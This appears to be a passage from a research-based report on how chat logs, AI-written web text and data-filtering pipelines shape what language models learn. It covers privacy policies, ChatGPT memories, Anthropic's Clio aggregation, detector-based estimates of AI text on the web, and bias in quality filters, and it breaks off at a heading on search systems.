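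These rules change often, and courts can override them. In late 2024 Anthropic did not train its models on users' conversations by default. In autumn 2025 it changed its privacy policy so that it could train on consumer chats if users allowed it, and extended retention to five years for those who did. The policy tracker ConductAtlas instead interprets the consumer terms as allowing training by default, with a right to opt out. That would include many more people, since plenty of users never open their settings. Since June 2026, under Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, even organisations with a zero-retention agreement must accept 30 days of storage to use the company's most capable models. In 2025 a court order sought by The New York Times overrode the normal deletion of ChatGPT conversations, although OpenAI objected on privacy grounds.

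Even if a user deletes a chat, Anthropic keeps it for up to two years if its software has flagged it as breaking the rules, and it keeps feedback for five years. Someone who deletes their whole history may therefore leave behind only the flagged conversations and the ones they rated.

### Whose conversations can train a model

Excluding business accounts mostly removes the work of people whose employers or universities bought an account for them, and has less effect on which subjects the logs cover. A nurse's question is excluded by default if the hospital pays for ChatGPT, but the same question from a freelance nurse's personal account may be included. Consumer logs still contain a lot of work. In a sample from Claude's consumer app, Anthropic (2025) classed 36% of use as coding and 12.4% as education.

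The effect of opting out is harder to judge, because the providers' policies give no figures for how many people do it or who they are. People discussing private matters seem more likely to opt out or use temporary chats. Suppose 10% of conversations concern an illness, and people withhold 40% of those but only 10% of the rest. Illness then makes up 6.9% of the usable conversations. But programmers may also be unusually likely to find the setting, which would reduce the share of code in the logs, and without data on who opts out, we can't tell which effect is larger.

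Opt-outs have exceptions for feedback and flagged conversations. When a user rates an answer, the whole conversation may become training material, according to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*. Google collects up to the last 24 hours of chats with a piece of feedback, even from people who have turned Keep Activity off. Anthropic's *How do I change my model improvement privacy setting?* states that the company may still use flagged conversations to improve its safety models after a user opts out. So some conversations from people who opt out remain, but they are an odd sample of those people's lives.

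All of this probably matters less than who uses an assistant. Anthropic compared each country's use of Claude with its working-age population. Singapore used it 4.6 times as much as its population would predict, India 0.27 times and Nigeria 0.2 times, so Singapore's rate was 23 times Nigeria's. Even if only half of Singapore's conversations were available and all of Nigeria's were, Singapore would still have more than 11 times as many per working-age person.

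### What ChatGPT notes about its users

ChatGPT's memory is a list of short notes about a user that the system can consult in later conversations. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examined the memories in data that 80 people had requested from OpenAI under European data protection law and donated for research. The files show when ChatGPT saved each memory and which message came just before. They contained 2,050 memories, belonging to 65 of the 80 people.

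For 96% of the memories, they found no sign that the user had asked for one. They counted a memory as requested if the user's message contained a phrase such as "remember", "note that", "save" or "forget", and only 84 messages did. This method would miss a request such as "keep in mind that I'm vegetarian". The phrases the paper lists are all in English, but 30 of the 65 people wrote mainly in other languages. If the full list was also in English, the method would have missed requests in those languages. The true share of requested memories could easily be a few times higher than 4%, but ChatGPT would still have saved most memories without being asked.

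The sample does not represent ChatGPT's users in general. Dash and colleagues recruited through Prolific, a website where people take part in studies, and accepted only people with at least 100 conversations and 90 days of active use. Nearly three quarters of the participants were men, two thirds were under 35, and almost all lived in Europe or the United States. People whose conversations were very private may also have been less willing to donate them.

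About 52% of the memories contained psychological information, a category that covers preferences and goals as well as emotions and beliefs. Of these memories, 73% recorded something the person wanted and only 14% an emotion. OpenAI designed the feature to keep details that will stay useful, so a wish to change careers is more likely to be saved than a bad week at work. OpenAI also says it trained ChatGPT not to save sensitive information unless asked, but 35% of participants with memories had at least one about their health.

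#### Most of the notes are accurate

On average, 84% of the words in a ChatGPT memory also appeared somewhere in the user's history. This is a weak test because a long history contains most common words, and the history included earlier memories that ChatGPT had written. The overlap with only the message that triggered the memory was 47%.

A better test gave a similar result. The researchers had GPT-4o, another OpenAI model, check whether each memory followed from the user's history. It rated 77% as directly stated or paraphrased, 14% as logical inferences, 5% as weakly supported and 4% as unsupported. Two of the researchers rated 50 memories themselves, and their ratings matched GPT-4o's about 94% of the time. Some of the unsupported memories were probably correct, since GPT-4o did not have access to files that users had uploaded. In other cases ChatGPT had guessed, as when it saved "User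 likes Nirvana" after someone asked for bands like Nirvana.

ChatGPT chose almost everything that went into these notes, and most of it was true to what people had said. This is evidence against the idea that an AI system distorts whatever it writes down. But a one-line note is easier to get right than a summary of a medical consultation, and the notes' accuracy doesn't show how much they left out. The conversations that produced the memories contained 22,971 messages, about 91% of which led to no memory.

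To see what a fuller memory would hold, Dash and colleagues trained or prompted other models to imitate ChatGPT's note-taking, then ran them on thousands of messages, including many from which ChatGPT had saved nothing. They scored how much each set of notes differed from the other, with 0 meaning that every note in the set had an equivalent in the other. The imitation notes scored about 0.46 against the real ones, while the real ones scored only 0.1 against the imitations. Part of this gap is inevitable because a long list will contain things that a short one does not, but it suggests that the unsaved messages did more than repeat what ChatGPT had already saved.

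Providers can also train models on notes like these. Google says it collects chat summaries and "personalized insights" from Gemini and may use such data to improve its models. A future model could then learn about a person partly from an earlier model's description of them.

### How conversations become statistics

Most of what outsiders know about the use of Claude comes from a system called Clio, which Anthropic now calls Anthropic Insights. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe how it works:

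1. A model reads each conversation and answers a question about it, such as what the user wanted, in at most two sentences of English with no names.
2. Software groups summaries that have similar meanings.
3. The system discards any group with too few conversations or too few accounts.
4. A model writes a title and a short description for each remaining group, and another check removes groups whose descriptions contain private information.

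Clio is good at counting topics. Tamkin and colleagues tested it on almost 20,000 invented conversations in 15 languages, and it put 94% of them in the right category. People who compared 200 real conversations with Clio's summaries judged 96% of the summaries accurate. The main fault was that summaries of long conversations sometimes left out user requests, usually the less harmful ones.

An accurate topic label can still leave out most of what matters about a conversation. In WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, someone asked the assistant to explain logically "why life is not nothing but a cruel joke". Clio grouped the conversation under "Ethics and social behavior analysis", a title that would fit whether the question came from a philosophy student or a person in despair.

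The wording of the analyst's question can also distort the results. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) warns that if the question asks for a problem in every conversation, the model will find one, however small. Group descriptions also sometimes "assume the worst", partly because the instructions favour clear descriptions of harmful behaviour. Anthropic withheld one entire set of results from researchers at Oxford because it suspected that a badly phrased question had made the results misleading.

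*Human–AI Collaboration at Scale* (Shao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) shows how much an outside team can still learn from a provider's records. Anthropic ran the team's questions on 249,834 Claude conversations from two weeks in spring 2026 and gave the researchers only the groups and counts. Of the conversations they could assess, 56% involved tasks with serious consequences, such as ones that affected other people or were hard to undo. High-stakes conversations were nearly twice as long as trivial ones, and users were less likely to accept the output unchanged. No survey could easily cover so many people. But everything people asked for was grouped into 185 kinds of request, about one for every 1,350 conversations, and the researchers acknowledge that they could not examine any individual conversation.

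### What a minimum group size removes

The minimum in the third step protects privacy. Tamkin and colleagues count information as private if it could identify a village of 100 people or a business of 15, so Clio is designed to leave out very small communities. The researchers do not state the minimum, but *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a paper on extracting private information from Clio's output, uses 50 conversations as an example.

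Suppose an analyst samples 10,000 conversations, each from a different person, and publishes only groups of at least 50.

| Use | Conversations | Published |
|---|---|---|
| Fixing computer code | 6,000 | Yes |
| Drafting emails | 3,400 | Yes |
| Twenty rare uses, 30 conversations each | 600 | No |

The published report covers 94% of the conversations but only two of the 22 uses. If the analyst calculates percentages from the published groups alone, coding's share rises from 60% to 64%. One of the omitted uses might be writing to a relative in prison, and a reader of the report could not tell that anyone had done it.

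In practice, Clio may put the prison letters into a larger group. They would then count towards the total, but under a title such as "Draft personal correspondence". Tamkin and colleagues list poor grouping of rare topics and overly broad titles among its limitations.

A larger sample helps because the minimum is a fixed number. Among 250,000 conversations, a use with the same 0.3% share would appear about 750 times and pass. Only uses rarer than one in 5,000 would usually fall short, although among 100 million users that is still 20,000 people. Breaking the results into smaller groups brings the problem back. If the 750 conversations came equally from 25 countries, each country would have only 30. Anthropic also suppresses combinations that fall below its minimum, so the report could show that people write to relatives in prison but not which countries those people are in.

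Anthropic plans to raise its minimums substantially. It asked privacy specialists at Imperial College London to try to identify users from published groups. They identified nobody but linked one group to a particular open-source project. Higher minimums will make such links harder to find, but they will also hide more rare uses. Anthropic does not apply the minimums when its staff look for misuse, so they can investigate rare harmful uses that its public reports would never show, while rare harmless uses do not get this attention.

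### Chat logs as evidence about people

People usually open a chatbot because they want something. Someone who sleeps badly 15 nights a year and asks for advice after five of them leaves five conversations about insomnia and none about the 350 good nights. A model that learned about sleep only from such logs would greatly overestimate how badly people sleep. The same goes for marriages, jobs and children, which people are more likely to discuss with an assistant when something has gone wrong.

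The logs also contain conversations that aren't tasks. Shao and colleagues found nothing to act on in 34% of conversations, and Tamkin and colleagues found groups of people interpreting their dreams or playing Dungeons & Dragons. People also use Claude for many kinds of work. Anthropic (2026) identified more than 3,000 work tasks, and the ten most common made up only 24% of the sampled conversations.

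Chat logs also record people whom older archives mostly missed. Enslaved people appear in the Dutch East India Company's wills only as others described them, whereas chatbot users write in their own words, often about matters too small or private for an official file. According to one of the ChatGPT memories, a user relies on the chatbot's advice because they have little access to doctors and not much money. A hospital's records would probably not mention this person on the days when they couldn't get an appointment. Logs like these may be better evidence of everyday worries than anything earlier generations left.

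Chat logs need careful reading because a reader cannot tell from a log whether the user meant what they typed. A question about poison may come from a novelist, and some users are only testing the software. Requests also differ between services. When Tamkin and colleagues compared public collections of conversations, they found that WildChat contained many requests for image-generator prompts, while LMSYS-Chat-1M contained more attempts to test a model's limits. Someone who studied only one of these collections would get a skewed idea of what people want from a chatbot.

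Some of the missing context can be recovered. For its *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026), Anthropic linked survey answers to data on how the same people used Claude, which let it compare their use with their expectations about work. The donated ChatGPT histories went further because they let researchers read the conversations themselves, with the users' consent. But such histories are too sensitive to publish, and Dash and colleagues have promised to delete their copies within three years of finishing the study.

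## How much of the web AI now writes, and how that text differs

Providers keep chat logs private, but anyone can sample public web pages and estimate what share AI has written. In three large studies published in 2026, the estimates were about 10%, 24% and 35%. The figures differ because the studies counted different things, though all three include pages that a model edited as well as pages it wrote from scratch.

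### Three estimates and what they count

Pew Research Center's *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* gives the lowest figure. Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) ran a detector called Open Pangram on 490,000 English-language pages from Common Crawl, a public archive that copies part of the web about once a month. The detector flagged 10% of the pages in the July 2026 snapshot. A snapshot contains whatever the crawler finds that month, including many pages older than ChatGPT.

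*The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) also used Common Crawl, sampling 5.1 million pages in all languages. It left out pages with fewer than 500 characters of main text and corrected for the detectors' mistakes.

Dolezal, Alam and colleagues looked only at new material in *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet* (2026). For each month, they took one English page per site from pages that the Internet Archive, a non-profit that archives web pages, had just saved for the first time.

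| | Bestvater and colleagues | Visokay and colleagues | Dolezal and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-written share | 10% | 24% | 35% |
| Share of what | All English pages in a snapshot | Pages with enough text, in any language | Newly archived English sites |
| Date | July 2026 | August 2026 | First half of 2025 |
| Corrected for detector error | No | Yes | No |

The age of the pages explains much of the difference between 10% and 35%. Bestvater and colleagues' detector also flagged 35% of pages dated after ChatGPT's release. If those pages are typical of newer ones, and the detector wrongly flags 1% of older ones, about a quarter of the snapshot would have to be newer than ChatGPT to produce the overall 10%. However, Pew Research Center warns that only 10 to 15% of pages have a date and that these are not a random subset.

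The two 35% figures match partly by coincidence. One covers sites that were new in early 2025, and the other covers pages published from December 2022 to July 2026. The second group mixes pages from early 2023, when AI-written text was rare, with much more recent ones.

The gap between 10% and 24% is harder to explain, because both studies describe mid-2026 and rely mainly on the same detector. The gap is wider for English pages alone, where Visokay and colleagues put the AI-written share at about 33%. They calculate that their detector would flag 13 to 19% of English pages if they kept short pages and didn't separate the main text from menus and footers, which is closer to 10% but still above it. Different cut-off scores may explain some of the remaining gap. Bestvater and colleagues' cut-off flagged about 1% of pages from before ChatGPT, while Visokay and colleagues' flagged 4.5% of early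 English pages. A cut-off that wrongly flags fewer human pages usually misses more AI-written ones.

Visokay and colleagues cite an analysis by the company Graphite, which found that nearly half of new English-language articles were primarily AI-generated.

### Correcting for a detector's mistakes

A detector can flag text that a person wrote (a false positive) or miss text that AI wrote (a false negative). Let p be the true share of AI-written pages, s the fraction of those pages that the detector catches, and f the fraction of human pages it wrongly flags. Then:

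**flagged share = p × s + (1 − p) × f**

Solving for p gives the correction:

**p = (flagged share − f) ÷ (s − f)**

On English text, Open Pangram catches about 72% of AI-generated documents in a standard test collection, and its false positive rate, f, is 4.5%. Suppose AI wrote 200 of 1,000 pages. The detector would flag 144 of them and 36 of the 800 human pages, for a total of 180, or 18%. Correcting for both kinds of error gives (18 − 4.5) ÷ (72 − 4.5) = 20%, the true share. The method can therefore produce a good estimate for the web as a whole, even though the detector is unreliable on any single page because people wrote a fifth of the pages it flagged.

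If AI wrote only 10 of the 1,000 pages, the detector would flag about 52, roughly five times the true number. With these error rates, the two kinds of mistake cancel out when the true share is about 14%. Raw counts are too high below that point and too low above it, so they make growth look slower than it is. A rise from 1% to 20% would appear as a rise from about 5% to 18%.

Visokay and colleagues measured the false-positive rate, f, on pages crawled before 2022, assuming that people wrote nearly all of them. As a check, they ran a newer commercial detector on 20,100 of these pages, and it flagged two. They had no such check for the true-positive rate, s, because nobody knows which of today's pages are AI-written. They relied instead on labelled test collections, some of which were generated by models from 2023.

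Visokay and colleagues' main estimate has a 95% range of 22.9 to 24.4%, which probably understates the uncertainty. The number of flagged texts can rise because more text is AI-written or because the detector wrongly flags more human text than it used to. Their model assumes that the detector's error rates changed only once, after 2021. Fifteen versions of the model that share this assumption gave estimates of 22.3 to 24.2%. A small pilot that let the false-positive rate keep changing gave estimates between 9 and 22%.

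Newer models could push the error in the opposite direction. For *DeGenTWeb*, He and Govindan (2026) built a tool that labels a whole site as AI-dominated if most of its prose appears to be AI-generated. The tool uses Binoculars, an open detector. Visokay and colleagues also used Binoculars, but it influenced their results much less than Open Pangram did. In 2025 the tool recognised nearly all the test sites that He and Govindan had made with the website builder Wix, but it recognised none of the 67 more they made in September 2026. They found that 20.9% of sites crawled between January and July 2026 are AI-dominated, which is therefore a lower bound.

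### Where AI-written text is most common

Visokay and colleagues ranked sites by PageRank, which scores a site higher when many well-linked sites link to it. The top group contains a few hundred sites, including WordPress.org and the Internet Archive, and 11.6% of its pages are AI-written. The share is 27.5% in the bottom group, which makes up 90% of all sites. Adjusting for page length, language and type of web address barely changes these figures. The two least-linked groups hold 70.5% of pages and account for 78.8% of the increase in AI writing since December 2021.

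The ending of a web address matters too:

| Ending | Bestvater and colleagues (English, uncorrected) | Visokay and colleagues (all languages, corrected) |
|---|---|---|
| .com | 9.4% | 29.5% |
| .org | 4.6% | 14.6% |
| .edu | 1.0% | 6.1% |
| .gov | 0.8% | 5.8% |

The studies agree on the order even though their levels differ widely, which is reassuring. The 0.8% for .gov rests on only about five flagged pages out of 669. The .gov and .edu domains belong mainly to American institutions, so these rows are weak evidence about governments and universities elsewhere.

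AI had written or edited an estimated 32.8% of English-only pages in August 2026, compared with 17% of pages with no English. The second figure is much less certain because Open Pangram detected only 36% of the AI-generated text in a test collection of other languages, and more than half of the non-English pages are in languages for which Visokay and colleagues had no test material. English had the higher share in every version of their model that allowed the AI-written share to change over time, but the other languages, which are combined into a single figure, could easily differ widely from one another.

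### Small sites and the record of ordinary life

The least-linked sites include those of a Swedish rabbit breeder, a dog-walking service in Louisville, an Elks Lodge in Florida and a Zurich city council. Visokay and colleagues give these as examples of small sites, not of sites that use AI. Dog-walking services rarely leave their papers to an archive, so a website may be most of what survives of one, while a large institution leaves many other records. If AI-written text is spreading fastest on small sites, it is changing the part of the record with the fewest other sources to back it up.

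The evidence for this is better for businesses than for private life. He and Govindan found many AI-dominated sites among businesses such as plumbers and clinics, but few among personal and organisational sites. About 80% of AI-dominated sites had a clear financial motive, compared with 60% of the others. Some AI-dominated sites have little to do with ordinary life. One group of 18 sites that shared an advertising account carried more than 290,000 posts under invented authors' names.

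Lighter use of AI may still be common on personal sites. If a gardening club's secretary asks a chatbot to tidy up a notice about the summer fair, the page belongs in Visokay and colleagues' count, but that doesn't make the club's site AI-dominated. Visokay and colleagues also cite an audit of 186,000 articles from American newspapers in summer 2025, which detected AI use in roughly 9%, mostly at small local outlets.

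AI's share of the web can rise without people writing any less. If 1,000 human-written pages stay online and AI adds 380, the AI share reaches 27.5%. Some of the new pages may even add information that would otherwise be missing, as when a dog walker who would never have written a website gets one with accurate prices and opening hours.

The record loses more when AI-written text replaces something a person would have written. He and Govindan found signs of this on 34,172 sites that had pages from both before and after ChatGPT's release. On 14% of them, the later pages looked distinctly more like AI output, compared with about 1% when the researchers shuffled the dates. Other sites had changed purpose. CGS.org once belonged to the non-profit Center for Governmental Studies but later hosted generic blog posts on subjects from the weather to tattoos, and the centre's old pages survive only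 in copies.

All these studies miss much everyday writing. Common Crawl can't reach most of the large social media platforms or pages behind a login, and Visokay and colleagues' minimum length excludes single comments and reviews. These shares also don't describe the text a model learns from, since developers filter crawled pages before training.

### Six beliefs about AI-written text

Dolezal and colleagues also tested six common beliefs about how AI-written text is affecting the web. They scored 33 monthly samples on six measures and calculated how closely each measure tracked the AI-written share across months. A correlation of 0 means no linear relationship. The p-value is the probability of a correlation at least as strong as the one observed if there were no real relationship, and researchers usually call a result significant when its p-value is below 0.05.

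| Belief | Measure | Correlation | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideas are becoming more alike | Similarity of meaning between pages | 0.47 | 0.004 |
| Writing is becoming more cheerful | Share of pages that software rates as positive | 0.56 | 0.0003 |
| False claims are becoming more common | Share of claims that fact-checkers refuted | −0.19 | 0.27 |
| Pages link less to other sources | Outbound links per 1,000 words | −0.12 | 0.48 |
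| Text is becoming longer and emptier | How much the text can be compressed | −0.02 | 0.89 |
| Writing styles are converging | Overlap in three-letter sequences | 0.24 | 0.17 |

Only the first two results are significant. In a survey of US adults, between 61% and 83% agreed with each belief, and the most widely held was that styles are converging.

Of the two significant effects, the difference in tone is much larger than the difference in similarity. AI-written sites had an average positivity score of 0.70, compared with 0.34 for other sites. On a scale where 1 means identical in meaning, AI-written sites averaged a similarity of 0.070 to one another, while other sites averaged 0.053. The AI-written figure is about a third higher, but both groups are still very varied.

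The other four results are weaker evidence than they may appear. Fifty fact-checkers each assessed claims from five articles, so they covered at most 250 articles, or fewer than eight a month. Samples that small could easily miss a real change in accuracy. For style, the measured value was 0.24, but with only 33 months of data, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly −0.11 to 0.54. That range includes the 0.47 found for meaning, so styles may well be converging too.

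### Why the monthly correlations don't establish cause

The AI-written share of new sites rose through most of the period, so it will correlate with almost anything else that rose between 2022 and 2025. The mix of new sites may have shifted towards online shops, for example, or the Internet Archive may have changed which pages it saves. Dolezal and colleagues report only the plain correlations. A stricter test would check whether similarity rose most in the months when the AI share rose most.

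Their direct comparison of AI-written sites with other sites depends less on timing, but the two groups may contain different kinds of site. He and Govindan found that AI-dominated sites more often sell goods and services, and sites like these praise what they sell whether or not AI writes them. Comparing AI-written shop sites with other shop sites would show how much of the cheerfulness comes from AI.

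*Can We Still Trace L1 Signals?* (2026) shows how a before-and-after comparison can overstate the effect of large language models. The researchers trained software to identify scientists' native languages from their papers in English. Its score was 10 to 12 percentage points lower on papers written since large language models appeared than on the oldest papers, which suggests that scientists' English has become more uniform. But most of the fall coincided with the arrival of better machine translation around 2016, and the later fall was not statistically significant.

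### Is AI-written text less diverse?

Researchers disagree about this partly because they measure different kinds of diversity. One kind is the range of words within a single text. *Linguistic Characteristics of AI-Generated Text* (Terčon and Dobrovoljc, 2025) reviewed 44 studies, and nearly all those that measured vocabulary found a narrower range in AI-generated text. More than half of the 44 studies used GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT.

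More recent models give the opposite result. *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not* (Shan, Lee and Hao, 2026) compared human writing with the output of eight models in five genres. The AI-generated texts had a more varied vocabulary than the human ones, by about two standard deviations. When models edited human texts, vocabulary variety rose only slightly.

A model could use a rich vocabulary in every essay and still write all its essays alike. *emb-diversity* (Su, Velayuthan et al., 2026) measured how much essays differ from one another, using about 800 human essays and about 800 AI-generated ones on the same topics. The average distance in meaning was almost the same between two human essays (0.825) as between two AI essays (0.824), but the average distance in style was 0.348 for the human essays and only 0.089 for the AI ones.

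This is nearly the reverse of what Dolezal and colleagues found on the web, where meaning converged and style showed no significant change. The difference in meaning could come from the choice of topics. Su and colleagues held topics constant, but website owners choose their own, and AI-written sites may resemble one another because many sell similar things. The two studies also measured style differently. Su and colleagues used software trained to recognise writing style, while Dolezal and colleagues measured overlap in three-letter sequences, which depends heavily on the words a page's subject requires.

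Text length may also distort the web result. *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization* (2026) argues that length affects the kind of similarity score Dolezal and colleagues used to compare meaning. Visokay and colleagues estimate that AI-written text is about twice as common on long pages as on short ones, so some of the apparent convergence could be due to length.

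Specific habits of AI writing are easier to track. Bestvater and colleagues found that em dashes became about twice as frequent on newer pages between early 2023 and 2026. Words that models overuse, such as "delve" and "tapestry", also doubled in frequency, but almost all of that increase came before mid-2024, even though the share of AI-written pages has kept growing since. Newer models probably overuse different words. If so, a fixed list of words will gradually miss more AI-written text.

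Text seems to converge less when people edit it carefully. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026) examines 44 years of papers from a leading conference on human-computer interaction. Vocabulary became more varied and sentence lengths varied as much as before, although four-word phrases shared between papers were about a tenth more common in 2021–2025 than in the previous decade. The paper attributes the continued variety to researchers adopting AI tools unevenly and revising what the tools produce. *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate* (2026) also suggests that the effect depends on how people use AI. Writers' metaphors became more alike when AI supplied the ideas but stayed almost as varied when it only refined them. Convergence may therefore be strongest on sites where AI supplies the ideas and nobody revises the text, which is a reason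 to study those sites separately.

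## How training text is chosen and what models learn from it

Developers discard most of what a web crawler collects before they train a model. Companies rarely publish the details, but the Allen Institute for AI, an American non-profit, has documented the process for its open Olmo 3 models. *Olmo 3* (2025) gives the share of data removed at most steps, so outsiders can follow a web page from the crawl to the model.

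### From crawl to corpus

The web part of the corpus starts with 252.6 billion documents from 104 Common Crawl snapshots, which run to the end of 2024. Software extracts the text from each page. Simple rules then drop pages from known spam and adult sites, pages that are very short or very long, and pages full of symbols or repetition. A language detector drops everything that isn't in English. The developers then remove duplicates and choose among the remaining pages by topic and quality.

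| Step | Documents left | Removed at this step |
|---|---|---|
| Rules and language detection | 38.8 billion | 84.6% |
| Exact copies | 12.8 billion | 67% |
| Near-copies | 9.8 billion | 23% |
| Passages repeated across pages | 9.7 billion | 14% of the text |
| Choice by topic and quality | At most 3.15 billion | At least 67% |

At most one document in 80 is kept. Many of the others were spam or copies of a page that was kept, so the share of the record lost is smaller than the share of documents removed. But all pages in other languages are removed.

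Removing copies can also change which version of a text stays in the corpus. When several pages are nearly identical, the developers keep the one crawled most recently. If a club runs an old notice through a chatbot and only a few words change, the corpus could keep the edited notice instead of the original.

To decide how much of each topic to include, the developers trained many small models on different mixtures and tested them on mathematics, code and general questions. They used the results to predict which mixture would score best. That mixture contained far more science and software than the web does. The average token of GitHub code appears about three times in the final corpus, while web pages supply about 0.55 tokens for every one available. At this step in the retention chain, code's rate is therefore more than five times that of web pages.

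Desai and colleagues treat steps like these as appraisal. Many of the tests that guided the appraisal for Olmo 3 were exam questions and programming problems, and a page about a village fair will rarely help a model with either.

A language model does some of the appraisal. The developers also collected 238 million PDFs, mainly from academic sites, and had Google's Gemma 3 look for sensitive personal information and identify the type of document. They removed documents with such information unless they were of a type that people normally publish. For example, the rule keeps a conference paper that names its author's employer but removes a bank statement. This step removed 4.9% of the PDFs that reached it. Desai and colleagues argue that privacy depends on context, so a rule based on document type is better than searching for names. But private papers are some of the best evidence of ordinary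 life, and a filter that protects the people in them will leave that evidence out.

### How a judgement of value becomes a score

A quality classifier needs two piles of text, one that its makers consider good and one of ordinary web pages. It then estimates which pile a new page most resembles. A simple version adds up the evidence word by word, where g is how often a word appears in the good pile and o is how often it appears in the ordinary one:

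**score = log(g₁ ÷ o₁) + log(g₂ ÷ o₂) + …**

Suppose "because" is twice as common in the good pile, so each use adds 0.69 to a page's score. If "gonna" is four times as common in the ordinary pile, each use subtracts 1.39, and two uses of "because" offset one "gonna". Real classifiers weigh words and phrases together, but they still score a page by its wording, so a clear explanation of something false can outscore a rambling account of something true.

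The choice of good examples therefore matters a great deal. Early classifiers often used Wikipedia. Olmo 3's good examples come from four collections. ELI5 is drawn from a Reddit forum where people explain things in simple terms, while OpenHermes-2.5, UltraChat-200k and WildChat-1M consist wholly or partly of chatbot output. WildChat is the public collection of chatbot conversations mentioned earlier, so chatbot logs now help determine which web pages count as good.

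Classifiers used to choose training text can favour text that resembles exam questions. *Gaperon* (2025), a report on a set of French and English models, describes an experiment in which several classifiers ranked test questions hidden among ordinary web pages. A classifier trained on OpenHermes-2.5 and data from Reddit ranked the questions especially high. The classifier built for Gaperon did not significantly favour them, so the effect depends on the classifier's design.

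Another common method starts by having a language model rate a sample of pages. For the FineWeb-Edu corpus, a Llama model rated sample pages from 0 to 5 for educational value. A much smaller model, which needs less compute, then learned to predict those ratings so that it could score billions of pages. Corpus builders often keep only pages that score at least 3, so their selection depends on how the instructions to the first model defined educational value.

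Fortunately, the pages that pass the filter may not closely resemble the examples of good text used to train it. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) concludes that quality classifiers help mainly by removing the worst text. It also found that one classifier unintentionally favoured short sentences. Both findings suggest that a moderate cut-off would do less harm than a strict one. In *Olmo 3*'s example, the developers discard the lowest-scoring 40% of pages on a topic and repeat the top 5% seven times. They rank each page only against others on the same topic, so a football report isn't ranked against a physics lecture, but a football report in dialect is still ranked against those in standard English.

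### Whose text the filters remove

Desai and colleagues note that older research found quality filters tended to reject text from "poorer, less educated, rural areas". Recent studies have looked more at dialect and mentions of particular groups.

*Data Caricatures* (Deas, Vente and colleagues, 2025) examined African American Language, a variety of English with its own grammar, in 12 open corpora. Their detector classified 0.18% of documents as African American Language in RedPajama-v2, a lightly filtered corpus, and 0.0009% in FineWeb-Edu. Of the 16 filters they tested on web texts, 13 were more likely to remove African American Language than the English associated with white Americans. Two of the three exceptions used Wikipedia as an example of good text.

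The clearest case is the widely used C4 corpus, which excludes any page containing a word from a list of banned words, most of them sexual. The list removed about 8% of all documents but 37% of those that the detector classified as African American Language, based on counts in *Data Caricatures*. This step alone cut those documents' share of the corpus by about a third.

The detector behind these numbers makes many mistakes, so the size of the bias is uncertain, though its direction is plausible and matches earlier work. When native speakers checked a sample of the texts it had picked out from C4, they found features of the dialect in fewer than half, and in only 23% of those it scored highest. Many of the rest were lists of search terms and rappers' names. The comparison of 16 filters used only texts with high detector scores, so some filters may have been rejecting junk rather than dialect.

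The text that survives can also misrepresent the people who speak the dialect. Of the C4 texts in which the native speakers found features of the dialect, they judged 51% unlikely to be by a native speaker. Some came from companies imitating the dialect in advertisements. A developer who simply added more text with these features would also train the model on more imitations.

Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, tested the same banned-word list along with three other filters. Among sentences that at least one of the four filters flagged, the list flagged 76.8% of those that mentioned transgender people and 48.5% of those that mentioned cisgender people. These percentages don't show how often the list flags mentions of each group in general, because the researchers left out sentences that no filter flagged. The gap may be partly because flagged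 sentences about transgender people more often contain a sexual word than a slur. A list of slurs in the same study showed a small difference in the opposite direction.

Two linguistics students also read 500 of the sentences and would have kept 88.5% of the content that the filters flagged. For example, they would have kept a sentence from a review that compared a drag queen to the activist Sylvia Rivera. The researchers deliberately included many sentences on which the systems disagreed, so the students might have agreed with the filters more often in a random sample. Even so, the word lists clearly remove a lot of harmless text.

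Dropping the filters altogether has drawbacks too. Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2024), in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, trained 28 models and found a trade-off between scores on standard tests and the risk of toxic output. Quality filters can't simply replace toxicity filters, since *What Are They Filtering Out?* (2025) found that quality filters left most toxic text in place. Archivists can keep offensive material and add a note explaining its context. Corpus builders could try labelling such pages in a similar way.

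Filters can also work in one language and fail in another. *Toward Cross-Lingual Quality Classifiers for Multilingual Pretraining Data Selection* (2026) describes adding the same new examples to classifiers for several languages. Test scores rose by almost 0.5% for Spanish and 0.1% for French, but the model trained with the Arabic classifier seemed to do worse than one trained on unfiltered text.

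### Do AI systems favour AI-written text?

AI already writes perhaps a quarter of crawled pages. If filters kept AI-written pages at 1.5 times the rate of human-written ones, a 24% share would become 32% after one round of filtering. The evidence on whether filters favor AI-written pages is mixed.

The best evidence that quality classifiers respond to writing style comes from Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026), *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?* They had a language model rewrite 100,000 web pages in the style of Wikipedia while keeping the information. All three quality classifiers they tested scored the rewritten pages higher on average, up from about 1.2 to between 1.5 and 1.6 out of 5. Depending on the classifier, about 5 to 7% of pages scored too low to be kept before the rewrite but passed after it.

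The experiment doesn't separate the effect of the style from the effect of the author. A person who rewrote the pages like an encyclopedia might have raised the scores as much, and a model asked to write like a teenager might have lowered them. Model-written text is still likely to score higher in practice, because models write in an encyclopedic style far more readily than most people do. A business owner who asks a chatbot to tidy up a web page may also improve the page's chances of entering a training corpus.

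*One Model Is Not a Crowd* (Tripto, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared how often training-data filters keep human and AI text, and found that neither was clearly favoured. The researchers collected YouTube comments from 2018 and 2019 and had language models write comments on the same videos. They then joined the comments into longer documents and ran them through filters modelled on two real pipelines. The filters kept human comments about as often as the best AI comments, and more often than comments from a single model given no extra guidance. The single model did worse partly because it tends to repeat itself and the pipelines remove near-copies. The human comments probably also benefited because the researchers had already removed spam and toxic ones.

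#### Search systems

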